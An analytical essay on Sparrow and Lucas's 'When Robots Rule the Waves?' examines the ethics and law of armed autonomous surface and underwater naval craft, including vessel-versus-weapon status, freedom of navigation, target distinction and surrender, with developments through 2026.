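# Sparrow and Lucas on unmanned naval weapons in "When Robots Rule the Waves?"

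## The article, its authors and why war at sea is a separate case

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Since about 2007, philosophers and lawyers have argued over whether a state may ever use one, and for most of that time they had aircraft in mind. The military robots that people had seen at work were the Predator and Reaper drones that the United States flew over Iraq and Afghanistan, though these were remotely piloted. In *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, published in the *Naval War College Review*, Sparrow and Lucas (2016) turned to ships and submarines instead. Their article covers unmanned surface vehicles (USVs), which travel on the water, and unmanned underwater vehicles (UUVs), which travel beneath it.

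The article surveys five questions. Does an armed autonomous craft count as a vessel or as a weapon? What may it do in international waters, as opposed to a state's own? Are such craft compatible with freedom of navigation, the right of all states' ships to sail the high seas, which belong to no state? Can they follow the rules on who may be attacked and how much harm an attack may do? And what do the old duties of seafarers, especially toward people lost at sea, mean for how engineers design these craft and navies use them?

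Sparrow had presented the material in March 2015 at the *CRUSER Colloquium* (2015), an event held by the robotics consortium of the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. The abstract of the talk is close to the printed introduction, except that the 2015 claim that several of the issues "stand" as significant barriers to the ethical use of these craft in some roles became "may stand" in 2016.

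Sparrow and Lucas write as ethicists. They use the law as evidence of what people already agree on, but insist that it does not cover all of ethics. They keep to war among ships and submarines, and mostly leave out attacks from the sea on land targets and drones that fly from ships.

These rules belong to just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how people may fight. The part that governs conduct in the fighting is called *jus in bello*. Its principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm is excessive compared with its military gain. An attacker must also take feasible precautions, meaning all practicable steps to check a target and limit harm to civilians. Someone who has surrendered, or who is out of the fight because of wounds or shipwreck, is *hors de combat* and no longer a lawful target.

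### Two authors on opposite sides

Robert Sparrow teaches philosophy at Monash University in Australia and helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons. George Lucas is professor emeritus at the US Naval Academy and the Naval Postgraduate School. In *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, published three years before the joint article, Lucas (2013) named Sparrow among the leaders of the campaign for a ban and called such proposals premature and ill informed.

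Lucas thought talk of moral machines was a distraction. In his view, machines need to be safe, reliable and lawful, and engineers can test for that. The fifth of his eleven precepts is what he calls the modified Arkin test, after the roboticist Ronald Arkin. Under this test, a machine may replace a person once someone has shown that it follows the law of armed conflict and its rules of engagement at least as reliably as people do in similar circumstances. Testers must first measure human performance to set a benchmark. Lucas uses two further premises to argue that using a machine can be a duty as well as permissible. Commanders must reduce the risk to their own forces as much as they can, and they must choose the available means they expect to comply most closely with the law. If a machine does better on both counts, they are morally required to use it.

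That seems to permit robot submarines, but the sixth precept forbids anyone to leave the decision to attack solely to an unmanned system without human oversight. Lucas does not say there how close the oversight must be, which matters a good deal for a craft that is out of radio contact for weeks.

Lucas gave an underwater example in *Automated warfare* (2014). A UUV on a surveillance mission near disputed islands in the Pacific finds a foreign submarine surveying the seabed for minerals. The submarine flees into a marine sanctuary that a third state administers. A human captain would have standing orders to ask headquarters for clearance or else break off, and programmers can give the UUV the same orders. The example works, but it is an easy case because the UUV is only watching and can break off with little loss.

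Although Sparrow is a campaigner, he concedes a good deal to this view in *Robots and respect* (2016). He accepts that in narrow settings with few civilian objects, such as anti-submarine warfare, machines might distinguish targets very reliably, perhaps better than people. He therefore rejects the claim that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate. He objects instead to judging them against the error rates of human soldiers. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot defend himself by saying that other soldiers typically kill three. Sparrow holds that when innocent lives are at stake the standard is perfection, which people can be expected to aim at even though they seldom reach it. In his view, only someone who counts nothing but the final number of dead would settle for a machine that errs a little less often.

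A defender of Lucas can reply that the soldier in the example is excusing his own negligence, whereas an admiral choosing between a crew and a machine knows in advance that either will make some mistakes. Choosing the one that makes fewer does not seem like an excuse. This reply would weaken Sparrow's case if it rested on the benchmark alone.

Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons also rests on an argument about respect, which he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. On this account, the rules of war require anyone who decides to kill to relate to the enemy as one human being to another, and to recognise what makes him liable to attack. When a machine picks the target, nobody has made that decision about him. Sparrow acknowledges that one can treat the machine as a mere tool, in which case the relation holds between the target and the officer who launched it, much as it does with a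 cruise missile. He then appeals to convention, arguing that most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone treats that person like vermin, and that similar shared understandings already determine what counts as abusing a corpse or a prisoner. He admits that this makes the case against autonomous weapons much weaker than critics might like, but he thinks it is strong enough to support a treaty.

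Sparrow and Lucas disagree about what the rules are for, and no sea trial could settle that. If the rules exist to protect people who should not be attacked, results are what matter, and a good enough machine can satisfy them. But even a machine with a perfect record may fall short if the rules are demands on whoever decides to kill.

In a note, Sparrow and Lucas say that they "deliberately undercommitted" on whether autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves, so as to concentrate on what is particular to the sea. They add that if such weapons are wrong everywhere, they are wrong at sea too. The article can therefore identify obstacles to using an autonomous weapon at sea, but it cannot show that using one is permissible. Even if an autonomous submarine passed on all five questions, Sparrow could still hold that no navy may use it.

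The wording also lets Sparrow and Lucas set aside their disagreement. Their working standard for ships that share the high seas is the one "required of human beings in similar circumstances", a phrase each author could accept while meaning something different by it. Lucas's test is how people actually perform. The rules require more of people than that, and Sparrow would say they require perfection.

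### Four features of war at sea

Sparrow and Lucas discuss war at sea separately because they think four features have made its customs distinctive and arguably more demanding than those of war elsewhere.

Sparrow and Lucas begin with the danger of the sea itself. Storms, reefs and drowning threaten sailors even in peacetime, and a crew that abandons ship after an attack may end up in freezing water or in a small raft thousands of miles from land. A soldier who climbs out of a wrecked truck is still in danger from the enemy, but usually not from his surroundings.

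The second feature is that life at sea is collective. Few people go to sea alone. The people aboard a vessel form a small society, or quite a large one on a big warship, with a shared interest in staying afloat.

Sparrow and Lucas derive the duty of rescue from these two facts. It is the obligation to help people lost at sea, enemies included, when the rescuer can do so without serious danger. They explain it as a kind of insurance. Every sailor is safer if all sailors expect help from one another, so every sailor has reason to spread the expectation and to punish those who ignore it. War strains this custom, but it also makes each sailor more likely to need rescue. Their claim that the duty has no direct analogue in land warfare is a little strong, since the First Geneva Convention obliges armies to search for and collect the wounded. But there is no peacetime custom on land of the same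 force, binding strangers of every nation, from which a wartime duty could grow.

Because people on a ship live collectively, the codes of naval war deal mainly with vessels, and with individuals mostly through their roles aboard. An attacker at sea, unlike a rifleman on land, can rarely target some of the people present without endangering all of them, and outsiders can rarely separate the captain's intentions from the crew's. It therefore makes sense to treat the ship as the thing that fights, surrenders or sinks. An unmanned craft fits this scheme badly because it has no crew to share a fate, which is one reason it is unclear whether to call it a vessel.

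The third feature favours autonomous weapons. The sea is sparsely populated, and the ships on it divide fairly naturally into participants in the war and non-participants. Modern sensors can tell a frigate from a ferry more easily than an insurgent from a farmer with a gun, and a warship cannot hide in a crowd. Warships may legally fly false flags, but Sparrow and Lucas expect autonomous systems to identify ships by their acoustic signatures and radar silhouettes, which are harder to disguise.

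Sparrow and Lucas make an exception for merchant ships that a belligerent has pressed into carrying troops or military cargo. Events have made that exception look larger. The journalist David Axe, writing for CEPA, a think tank, reports that Ukraine had struck 183 cargo ships, tankers and auxiliaries of Russia's "shadow fleet" by 19 July 2026, and that Russia retaliated against Ukrainian grain ships. Being able to tell a warship from a freighter easily doesn't help much in a campaign against commercial shipping.

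The fourth feature is that combatants and civilians share the same waters. On land, a general can often identify a front line or warn people to leave a town before a battle. The open ocean has no front lines or towns, and merchant ships and ferries have to keep sailing in wartime because modern states depend on seaborne trade. Sparrow and Lucas trace the customs that let neutrals keep using the sea while others fight on it to this sharing of the waters and to the relative ease of telling ships apart. These customs divide the sea into zones, from a state's internal and territorial waters through its exclusive economic zone to the high seas, and limit what belligerents may do in each.

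Sparrow and Lucas are careful about how much they conclude from this. The same just war theory applies at sea as on land or in the air, and the four features show what happens when people apply it in unusual surroundings. Most of the features have counterparts elsewhere. Pilots in air-to-air combat can also identify targets relatively easily, and a duty to help the helpless may exist in deserts and snowfields. In their closing pages they are bolder and write of dilemmas that "do not arise" for unmanned systems in the air or on land. The earlier, more modest claim is easier to defend. The sea changes how much weight familiar considerations carry, and the change is large in the case of free navigation.

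### The case for naval autonomy, and 2026

Sparrow and Lucas expected naval operations to be the next frontier for robotic weapons in "the coming decade(s)". They acknowledge that waves, currents and poor communications make the ocean hard for robots, but note that floating is easier than flying, surface craft move in only two dimensions, and there is almost no commercial traffic below the surface. They also consider submarine work so dangerous that removing people from it, where possible, is arguably a moral imperative. A submersible without a crew can be smaller and quieter, and it doesn't need to surface for oxygen or return to port to change crews.

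The decisive argument for autonomy under water is that remote control requires regular radio signals, which a submarine can't safely send. It survives by hiding, and any signal may give away its presence and position. Sparrow makes the same point in his own paper, where he says that submarines must keep a communications blackout before and during combat, which effectively rules out a major role for remotely operated ones. An unmanned submarine therefore almost has to be autonomous to be useful in war. Surface vessels can stay in contact with a human operator, so there is less pressure to make them autonomous, though Sparrow and Lucas thought military and economic incentives would favor autonomy there too.

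The US Navy tested a robot boat called Spartan Scout with machine guns as early as 2002 and fired missiles from it in 2012. By 2016 it also had software that let one person supervise several boats at once, and Sea Hunter, a trimaran designed to trail enemy submarines by itself, was about to begin trials. Sparrow and Lucas most often had in mind a large experimental submersible that might one day do everything a manned submarine does.

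Ten years later the forecast has held up, at least for surface vessels, though people remotely steered the boats that did most to confirm it. After losing most of its warships in 2022, Ukraine attacked the Russian fleet in the Black Sea with explosive boats that operators steer by satellite, some carrying remotely aimed guns. Axe notes in an article for CEPA that such boats tend to get lost under heavy radio jamming, which is a reason to expect more autonomy in the next generation.

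The United States began using sea drones in its operations later. In March 2026 the Pentagon confirmed that it had drone speedboats on patrol in its operations against Iran, according to a Reuters report in The Annapurna Express, *US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran*. In June a Navy sea drone picked up the two crew members of an Army helicopter that had gone down off Oman. Walsh (2026), in *The Navy is spending billions to develop a new tool*, describes this as the first rescue of US troops by an unmanned vessel. On 12 July three explosive Corsair boats struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the Iranian naval base of Bandar Abbas. US Central Command called the strike the first American use of sea drones in combat, in a statement that D'Urso (2026) reproduces in *U.S. Employs Armed Surface Drones In Combat For The First Time*.

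No public evidence shows a Corsair selecting a target for itself, so for now it is safest to call it a boat that can navigate autonomously. That is not enough to make it an autonomous weapon system in the sense that worried Sparrow and Lucas. Blenkin (2026), in *Saronic pitches Corsair USV to the ADF*, calls the type an autonomous surface vessel, and D'Urso describes the three boats approaching the base independently. Central Command did not explain in its statement how they found their way or who chose the point of impact. The released footage includes a view from aboard one of the boats on its final run. Since the boat then blew up, it must have been transmitting, so a person ashore may well have been watching and perhaps steering. The target was also a fixed installation, which planners could have picked days before. The strike is in any case at the edge of Sparrow and Lucas's subject,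 since the boats hit a shore facility and a docked submarine.

In October the Navy deployed a larger craft. The acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, announced that the carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and its escorts had deployed on the 8th with a medium-sized USV, the first US carrier strike group to do so. Vincent (2026) reports in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* that the Navy would not identify the craft. It was very probably Seahawk, a successor to Sea Hunter, because its maker, Leidos, had said a month earlier that Seahawk was with that group, in a press release carried by Seapower Magazine, *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (2026).

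Leidos built Seahawk to navigate by itself and to run for months without a crew or maintenance. When delivered in 2021, it was unarmed and carried surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026). The Navy has not released details of its current equipment. Cao invited his audience to "imagine having more guns out there", but he may have meant Seahawk or only the ships he hopes for. Seahawk is therefore an autonomous ship, but it is not known whether it is a weapon of any kind.

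The least public information is available on underwater systems, where Sparrow and Lucas thought the case for autonomy was strongest. Cao said that the Navy had used UUVs to clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz, and that nothing else could have done the job in contested waters. He did not say which models it used or how much they did without a human operator.

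## Vessel or weapon, and the freedom to sail the high seas

A UUV that only clears mines is clearly not a weapon, but one that carries torpedoes and picks its own targets is much harder to classify. Sparrow and Lucas think much of the ethics depends on whether it is a vessel or a weapon. A vessel has a right to sail the high seas and, under certain conditions, to pass through other states' waters, but it also has duties, such as keeping a lookout and helping people in the water. A weapon has no such rights or duties, and the person who launches it is responsible for its use.

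The rules of naval war deal mainly with vessels, so whether a system is classed as a vessel or a weapon matters more at sea than on land. People aboard take their status from the ship, and McLaughlin (2025), in *Some current (and enduring) challenges in the application and interpretation*, argues that even the civilian crew of a navy's supply ship are lawful targets along with it. If a craft's classification is unclear, it is also unclear which other rules apply to it.

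Sparrow and Lucas report an emerging consensus among lawyers that autonomous craft above a certain size are vessels, while remotely piloted craft are extensions of the ships that control them. They add that a craft seems more like a vessel the more it does by itself and the more roles it can fill.

### Three craft under two labels

An explosive boat of the kind Ukraine uses, which destroys itself on impact, fits the weapon label well because an officer chooses the target, sends the boat and is responsible for the result. Treating it as a vessel makes less sense, since vessels have a duty to avoid collisions and this boat is built to ram its target. But a vessel's duty to keep a lookout would still matter on the way there, because the boat may cross a long stretch of sea and could endanger fishing crews it passes.

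A torpedo that can loiter for days before attacking is harder to classify as a vessel or a weapon. If it is a weapon, the officer's responsibility depends on what he knew when he launched it. An ordinary torpedo hits or misses within minutes, so that knowledge is still accurate. After several days, the intended target may have surrendered, or a neutral ship may have taken its place. Sparrow and Lucas concede that a delay of days rather than hours might make us doubt that such a weapon is discriminating enough. If the torpedo is a vessel, it must check for such changes before it strikes. But it would then have a right to roam the oceans, which seems absurd for a live warhead.

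A large autonomous submarine carrying torpedoes looks like a vessel because it travels for weeks, does several jobs and fires its own weapons. But a machine cannot be held responsible for a breach of a vessel's duties, so a person must be. If the submarine is classed as a weapon, that person is the officer who launched it, perhaps a month earlier and without knowing which ships it would meet.

One submarine can also count as both a vessel and a weapon in a single mission. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International Law and the Military Use of Unmanned Maritime Systems*, describe an American concept in which very large UUVs, which resemble submarines, would leave shore by themselves and release small torpedoes near a harbour or strait, where the torpedoes would wait as "intelligent mines".

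### Whether a warship needs a crew on board

Sparrow and Lucas said little about whether these craft could be warships, because they thought the question mattered mainly for attacks on the craft, not attacks by them. They underrated the question, because in a war between states only warships have belligerent rights, which include attacking the enemy, searching merchant ships and enforcing a blockade. An unmanned craft that counts as a ship but not as a warship could lawfully fight only in self-defence, or as an extension of a warship that launched and controls it. This would be a poor outcome for a navy, since its craft would have a vessel's duties without a warship's belligerent rights.

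The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, bears that state's marks, is commanded by a commissioned officer, and is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". The wording goes back to a 1907 treaty on turning merchant ships into warships. In 1856 states had abolished privateering, the licensing of private ships to attack enemy trade, and they wanted to ensure that converted merchant ships were really under naval control.

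Schmitt and Goddard thought unmanned craft could not meet this definition at the time. They weren't even sure such craft were ships, since treaties differ in how they define "ship" and other parts of the convention imply that a ship has a master and crew.

Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, were less ready to rule anything out. They found no sign that the drafters of 1907 meant to exclude unmanned craft, which nobody had in mind then. They expected the status of autonomous craft to depend on what states call them and whether other states agree, so they set out the consequences of calling one a warship, a torpedo or a mine. A warship has rights of passage and may fight. A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target or finished its run. Anyone who lays mines must keep control of them, record where they are and warn shipping.

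Sparrow and Lucas expect the designer's intention to decide many cases. A craft designed for a single use is likely to count as a torpedo, whereas one designed to be recovered and reused is not. This test works for the explosive boat but helps less with the loitering torpedo because, as they point out, it is hard to say when a self-guiding craft has missed its target or completed its run.

The US Navy has since stated its position in the 2022 edition of its *Commander's Handbook*, which allows an unmanned craft to be a warship if a commissioned officer commands it and a disciplined crew mans it "by remote or other means". Cynthia Parmley and Raul Pedrozo, professors at the Naval War College, explain the rule in the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022). The Chief of Naval Operations decides which craft qualify, and those that don't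 may fight only if a warship launches them.

The *Newport Manual*, a guide to naval law by an international group of experts, goes further. Under its 2025 edition, a vessel operating "independently of human decision-making" may still have its commander and crew ashore or on another ship. But the expendable, remotely controlled explosive boats used by Russia and Ukraine count as weapons under the manual, according to James Kraska, one of its original authors, in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025).

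The article *From technology to law* rejects much of this. It accepts that a drone can be a ship, carry a flag and have a commander ashore, but holds that the crew must be on board, so an armed drone without a crew aboard is a means of warfare, like a mine or torpedo. A fully autonomous drone also fails the command requirement, because an AI cannot hold an officer's commission. The article criticises the *Newport Manual* for relying on features, such as expendability, that are not in the treaty definition.

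That criticism is fair, but the requirement of a crew on board is less certain than the article suggests. The treaty says "manned by a crew" and does not say where the crew must be. In *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships*, Imura, a legal adviser to the Japanese navy, draws the opposite conclusion from the same history of privateering, arguing that the drafters cared about discipline, which sailors can be under at a console ashore as well as at sea. The on-board rule also has an odd result. *From technology to law* accepts that a sea drone could qualify as a warship if the only people aboard were there to work its guns, and it is hard to see why their presence should matter more than the presence of the people directing the craft.

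Imura does not extend this to craft that nobody supervises, because a commander has to be aware of the operations under his command, and with a fully autonomous craft he may not be. This is probably the best reading of the existing text. It means that an autonomous submarine, which has to stay out of contact to survive, could not be a warship, although it could be one under the *Newport Manual*.

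No public evidence shows that Ukraine has registered its sea drones as ships or classified them as warships, according to *From technology to law*. Ukraine usually calls them naval drones, strike drones or weapons. Lacking warship status matters less to Ukraine than it would to the United States, because Ukraine's boats set out from its own coast to hit targets in the same sea. A navy that wants unmanned craft to cross oceans for months at a time needs a warship's rights of passage much more.

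### Legal status and moral responsibility

Classifying a submarine as a warship may give it a right of passage, but it does not improve the submarine's sensors or show that anyone should have sent it to sea. The classification also does not settle Sparrow and Lucas's questions about what people may demand of an armed craft and who is to blame for any wrongful harm it causes.

Sparrow and Lucas suggest that a vessel must be able to recognise surrender while a weapon need not, and that craft we class as weapons may escape the duty of rescue. But if the label settled these duties, a navy could escape them by calling its vessels weapons. A better test, suggested by their remark about the loitering torpedo, is how much the craft has to decide after the last human decision. A torpedo that runs for ten minutes carries out a choice someone has just made, but an autonomous submarine at sea for a month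 may have to make many choices that nobody foresaw, so it seems right to demand more of it whichever name we give it.

In *The Unresolved Legal Status of Maritime Drones* (RSIS, 2024), Mei Ching Liu recommends that states classify these craft case by case. This is sensible because surface drones range from about one metre to over fifty metres in length, and many are unarmed. But it leaves each state to judge its own craft. Liu also warns that a state might deliberately leave its drones unclassified and use them to harass a rival's shipping, because the rival would then struggle to justify acting against them.

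### Passage through other states' waters

Whether an unmanned system is classed as a vessel or a weapon has its most immediate effects near a coast. A state must allow foreign ships innocent passage through its territorial sea, which extends up to twelve nautical miles. Innocent passage is continuous and prompt transit that does not harm the state's peace, good order or security, and submersibles must surface and show their flag. A torpedo or mine has no right of passage, and its presence without consent violates the coastal state's sovereignty.

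Sparrow and Lucas argue that if a state may exclude crewed ships for certain activities, it may exclude unmanned ships for the same activities. It may even have more reason to be suspicious of unmanned ships, since a foreign navy will send them into places where it would hesitate to risk a crew. They regard restricting unmanned ships to innocent passage as a partial solution.

Coastal states may not accept even that. Nasu and Letts think some will regard the passage of a craft that can start an attack by itself as harmful to their security, whatever its owner calls it, and may seize or destroy it. Some states already want notice before any foreign warship passes. If naval powers define "warship" too broadly, these states could respond by restricting crewed warships as well. Nasu and Letts suggest a compromise under which autonomous craft could pass with their targeting systems switched off,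 though a coastal state could not easily check that they were off.

The legal status of an unmanned craft became an issue in December 2016, a few months after Sparrow and Lucas published their article, when Chinese forces seized an American underwater glider some 50 nautical miles off the Philippines. A US survey ship was operating the glider to collect ocean data. The US government called it a "sovereign immune vessel", and China returned it five days later. Nasu and Letts argue that China had no right to take the glider, however it was classified, because it was US government property. The legal question would be harder if the craft were armed and travelling alone.

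### Drifting mines and the argument from fear

No coastal state can refuse entry to the high seas, and an autonomous craft seems at first to be free to go where it likes there if it does not endanger others. The collision regulations require every vessel to keep a lookout "by sight and hearing", which suggests that the lookout must be a person. Sparrow and Lucas see no reason why a machine that avoids collisions as well as a person does should not satisfy the rule.

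Sparrow and Lucas are more worried about how other ships will react. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out in *Waging warfare at sea* (2026) that most of those who cross the seas every day are neutral and have nothing to do with the fighting. Sparrow and Lucas argue on behalf of these neutrals roughly as follows.

1. Armed autonomous craft, or at least those that travel under water, are like sophisticated drifting mines.
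2. International law bans drifting mines that do not disarm themselves within an hour, even though the chance that one of them will strike any particular ship is small.
3. Fear of attack can keep merchant ships in port even when an attack is extremely unlikely, and freedom of navigation exists so that ships will sail.
4. Even very reliable autonomous weapons may therefore infringe that freedom.

The ban comes from the Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines. Both sides in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 had shown little restraint in using contact mines, which explode when a hull touches them, and states wanted to protect commercial shipping. The convention requires a drifting contact mine to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless when it misses. Lawyers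 now treat the core of these rules as binding on all states and apply them to modern mines too.

The ban probably does not support the conclusion. Small risks to individual ships can add up to serious losses for shipping as a whole. If every passage through some stretch of water carried a one in ten thousand chance of hitting a mine, no captain would have much to fear, but on average two ships would be lost in twenty thousand passages. A contact mine also destroys whatever touches it. An autonomous submarine that can tell a tanker from a destroyer might bring the losses close to zero, which would largely remove the reason for the ban.

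Control is a better reason for the comparison, because the hour in the 1907 rule begins when the person who laid the mine loses control of it. *From technology to law* proposes a similar rule for drones. A remotely operated or supervised drone would have to disarm itself within an hour of its operator losing control or oversight, and a fully autonomous one within an hour of losing contact with its headquarters. This seems reasonable for surface boats, but it would amount to a ban on submarines designed to keep silent. Sparrow and Lucas ask only that autonomous weapons can reliably make themselves harmless on instruction or after a set period.

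The obvious counterexample is CAPTOR, an American device moored in deep water that listens for enemy submarines and fires a torpedo at them without human approval. It arguably already meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system, though some legal experts class it as a launcher rather than a weapon. Versions have been in use since 1979 without significant international protest. Sparrow and Lucas accept that this counts against their argument, because it suggests that freedom of navigation need not rule out autonomous weapons in open waters.

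Sparrow and Lucas give three reasons for caution. CAPTOR stays in one place, so it seems less of a danger to navigation than a roaming craft. It hunts submarines, so crews on the surface may feel they have little to fear. And up to 2016, neither it nor any similar system had killed a non-combatant. Sparrow and Lucas expect opinion to change dramatically the first time an autonomous weapon at sea hits a merchant ship or, worse, a passenger ship.

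The point about staying in one place is the strongest of these, and the law of mines helps explain why. That law does not forbid using mines to frighten ships away. The *San Remo Manual*, an older guide to naval law, includes the aim of "deterring ships from entering an area" in its definition of a mine. Instead, the law requires belligerents to announce the danger zone so that neutral captains can go round it. A belligerent cannot usefully announce the position of a submarine that moves around an ocean and depends on secrecy.

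### Whether unfounded fear should count

If autonomous weapons proved safer for neutral shipping than crewed warships, it would be strange to say that they violate a right merely because shipowners wrongly believe otherwise. Sparrow and Lucas reply that beliefs about risk often contain hidden value judgements. A captain who would rather face a crewed submarine than a slightly safer robot may be expressing the view that only people should take responsibility for killing. Sparrow and Lucas add that freedom of navigation protects commerce, so beliefs about the danger may matter at least as much as the danger itself.

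The appeal to values brings back the general dispute over autonomous weapons, which Sparrow and Lucas had set aside, and the captain's preference carries moral weight only if the view behind it has some merit. A shipowner who stays in port because insurance costs too much is not expressing that view. The appeal to commerce does not depend on that view, but it applies too widely, since rumours can also empty a sea lane, and so can ordinary submarines, which the law permits. Fear does matter, and states should weigh it when they decide what to allow, but it seems a stretch to call fear by itself an infringement of the freedom to sail. States could also reduce the fear by publishing where such craft operate and how they have performed, though they would give up some secrecy.

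Sparrow and Lucas expect states to permit these weapons. They point to the military advantages and compare the coming debate to the one over submarines, which navies were eventually allowed to use. The American handbook and the *Newport Manual* both lean towards permitting them, as Sparrow and Lucas predicted. Nasu and Letts, who wanted states to agree on limits before deployment, also noted that states have rarely given up a weapon once it has proved useful.

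There is little evidence on how merchant shipping reacts. According to PAX's *The new tanker wars and risks to protected areas at sea* (2026), a briefing from a Dutch peace organisation, traffic in the Persian Gulf came almost to a standstill after the war on Iran began on 28 February 2026 and Tehran declared the Strait of Hormuz closed. The war left thousands of ships moored. This confirms that danger at sea can suspend freedom of navigation in practice without sinking most of the ships. But it is weak evidence of the effect of fear of autonomous weapons in particular, because merchant ships came under attack almost at once, so their owners' fear was well founded, and sea drones were at most one threat among several.

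The Black Sea has a similar problem. Ukraine has declared that all vessels bound for Russian or Russian-occupied ports are at risk, as Kraska notes for the Lieber Institute, and its attacks on merchant shipping have made the warning credible. War-risk insurance premiums would be the natural way to measure how much of the deterrent effect comes from sea drones, but there seem to be no public figures that separate the risk from drones from the risk from missiles and mines. Even those figures would mostly reflect the risk from boats that people steer remotely. Testing the argument from fear would require a stretch of sea where shipowners knew that autonomous weapons were operating but none had yet hit a merchant ship.

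## Telling lawful targets from unlawful ones, and weighing the harm

Whether shipowners have good reason to fear armed autonomous craft depends mainly on how well those craft can tell a merchant ship from a target. Sparrow and Lucas are fairly hopeful about this. They think that if robots can follow the rule of distinction anywhere, they will follow it at sea, most easily when hunting submarines.

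Sparrow and Lucas think lawful targets are easier to tell from unlawful ones at sea than on land, because there are few ships and sonar and radar identify them well. The task looks even easier under water, since few civilian submersibles have the size or sound of a military submarine, and they mostly work around oil rigs and seabed cables. Sparrow (2015) adds in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that every ship has a unique acoustic profile.

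The law of naval war also simplifies the task. On land, a commander has to determine who a person is and sometimes what that person is doing. At sea, as McLaughlin explains, the target is the ship or aircraft itself, so a machine need not classify each person on board.

### How much the other ships matter

An invented example shows how much these reasons establish. Suppose a system detects 95% of enemy craft, wrongly flags 1% of other craft as enemies, and attacks whatever it flags.

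| | Enemy craft | Other craft | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under water | 20 submarines | 5 submersibles | 19 | 0.05 |
| On the surface | 20 warships | 980 ships | 19 | about 10 |

Fewer than one attack in 300 hits the wrong craft under water, compared with about one in three on the surface. The system is equally accurate in both settings, but it has 980 chances to make a mistake on the surface and only five under water. To do as well on the surface as under water, it could wrongly flag only about one ship in 20,000.

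The example supports Sparrow and Lucas on submarines, but it also suggests that their case depends more on there being few other vessels in the water than on good sensors. The example also favors the system by assuming that it judges each vessel only once. On a month-long patrol, it would meet many ships repeatedly and might misjudge some of them the second or third time.

The surface is often busy. The ICRC counts about 112,500 merchant vessels of at least 100 gross tons at the start of 2025, and considers the risk of mistaking civilians for military targets high in crowded waters. Sparrow and Lucas make their claim chiefly for missions far from land, where it is plausible, but it is much less plausible in the Black Sea or the Persian Gulf, where navies have recently been using drones. The ICRC also rejects some scholars' view that the rules on distinction are more lenient at sea because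 attacks there endanger fewer civilians.

Evidence on how well machines identify ships is thin. In 2015 Sparrow thought that robust real-time recognition of objects from a moving vehicle, in natural light and varied surroundings, was beyond even the best computer vision. That judgement is now dated, as the boat maker MARTAC fits its USVs with an onboard vision system that classifies other craft in real time, without anyone watching a video feed, according to Naval News' *MARTAC USVs Gain Real-Time Machine Vision from SEA.AI* (2026). A general in Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that its newest Sea Baby drones have AI-assisted "friend-or-foe" targeting (Euronews, 2025). Taken literally, that label is not very reassuring, because it leaves out neutral ships such as freighters.

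Bahtic (2026) describes a more informative trial in *BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat*. A 14-metre boat patrolled an area, identified a simulated threat vessel by itself and chased it. In a separate run with a live gun, a person identified the target and authorised the attack, and the system then hit it from about a kilometre away. A former Royal Marine working the gun by hand had to get within about 500 metres for similar results. This is good evidence that the machine can aim, but we can learn little from one staged pursuit about how often it would chase the wrong boat. There seem to be no public figures for any armed craft on the two error rates that the example requires.

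### Neutral warships

Sparrow and Lucas think that even a machine with excellent sensors would face four hard cases: neutral warships, ships that have surrendered, ships too damaged to fight, and merchant ships.

A neutral warship looks like a target in every respect except its nationality. A distinctive radar or acoustic profile sometimes reveals that nationality, but several navies may operate the same class of ship. Russia has sold Kilo-class submarines to China, India, Iran, Algeria and Vietnam, so the problem also affects submarine hunting, supposedly the easiest case. When the profile is not enough, Sparrow and Lucas say, a machine would have to infer a ship's identity from its past movements and its behaviour towards the forces around it.

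One proposed remedy is to let autonomous craft attack only ships that are firing. John Canning, an early and influential figure in American debates about armed robots, suggested rules of this kind in 2006. Sparrow and Lucas object that this would make the craft much less useful for surprise attacks or for closing off an area. Sparrow adds that enemy crews would soon learn to hold their fire whenever one came near, and that they would do nothing wrong by holding it. He grants that a weapon has considerable military value if its mere presence stops the enemy from firing.

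Canning's rule would also leave some neutral ships unprotected. A neutral frigate may be shooting down a stray missile, and guards on a merchant ship may fire at an unmanned boat because it is heading straight for them, in which case the boat would have provoked the fire that made the ship a target. The rule protects surrendered ships much better, because they have stopped firing.

Canning also proposed aiming at the enemy's weapons instead of the people using them. The two are hard to separate on a ship because, as Sparrow points out, a shot at a naval gun may pierce the hull and endanger everyone on board.

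### Surrender and disabled ships

Sparrow thinks surrender will be harder for machines to recognise than ships are, because surrender is a matter of intention. People who surrender intend to stop fighting and to signal this so plainly that it would be unreasonable for the enemy to miss it. The signals vary with the setting, and some are false. Pretending to surrender in order to gain an advantage is perfidy, a war crime. A machine that treated every signal as genuine would be easy to trick, but one that dismissed too many would kill people who had given up.

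Surrender is also easier to recognise at sea in some ways, because warships signal it with flags and lights. In 2015, Sparrow thought machines could already read these reasonably well. A submarine can surrender by surfacing and flying a white flag while its crew comes on deck or takes to the boats, or by announcing its surrender over an underwater telephone. A year later, Sparrow and Lucas were less optimistic, calling it unclear whether robots would ever recognise surrender reliably. Both judgements can be right, since reading a flag is easier than deciding whether to believe it. An attacker that stays submerged and identifies ships by sound cannot see a flag or a lamp, so it would have to raise a camera above the water and risk discovery.

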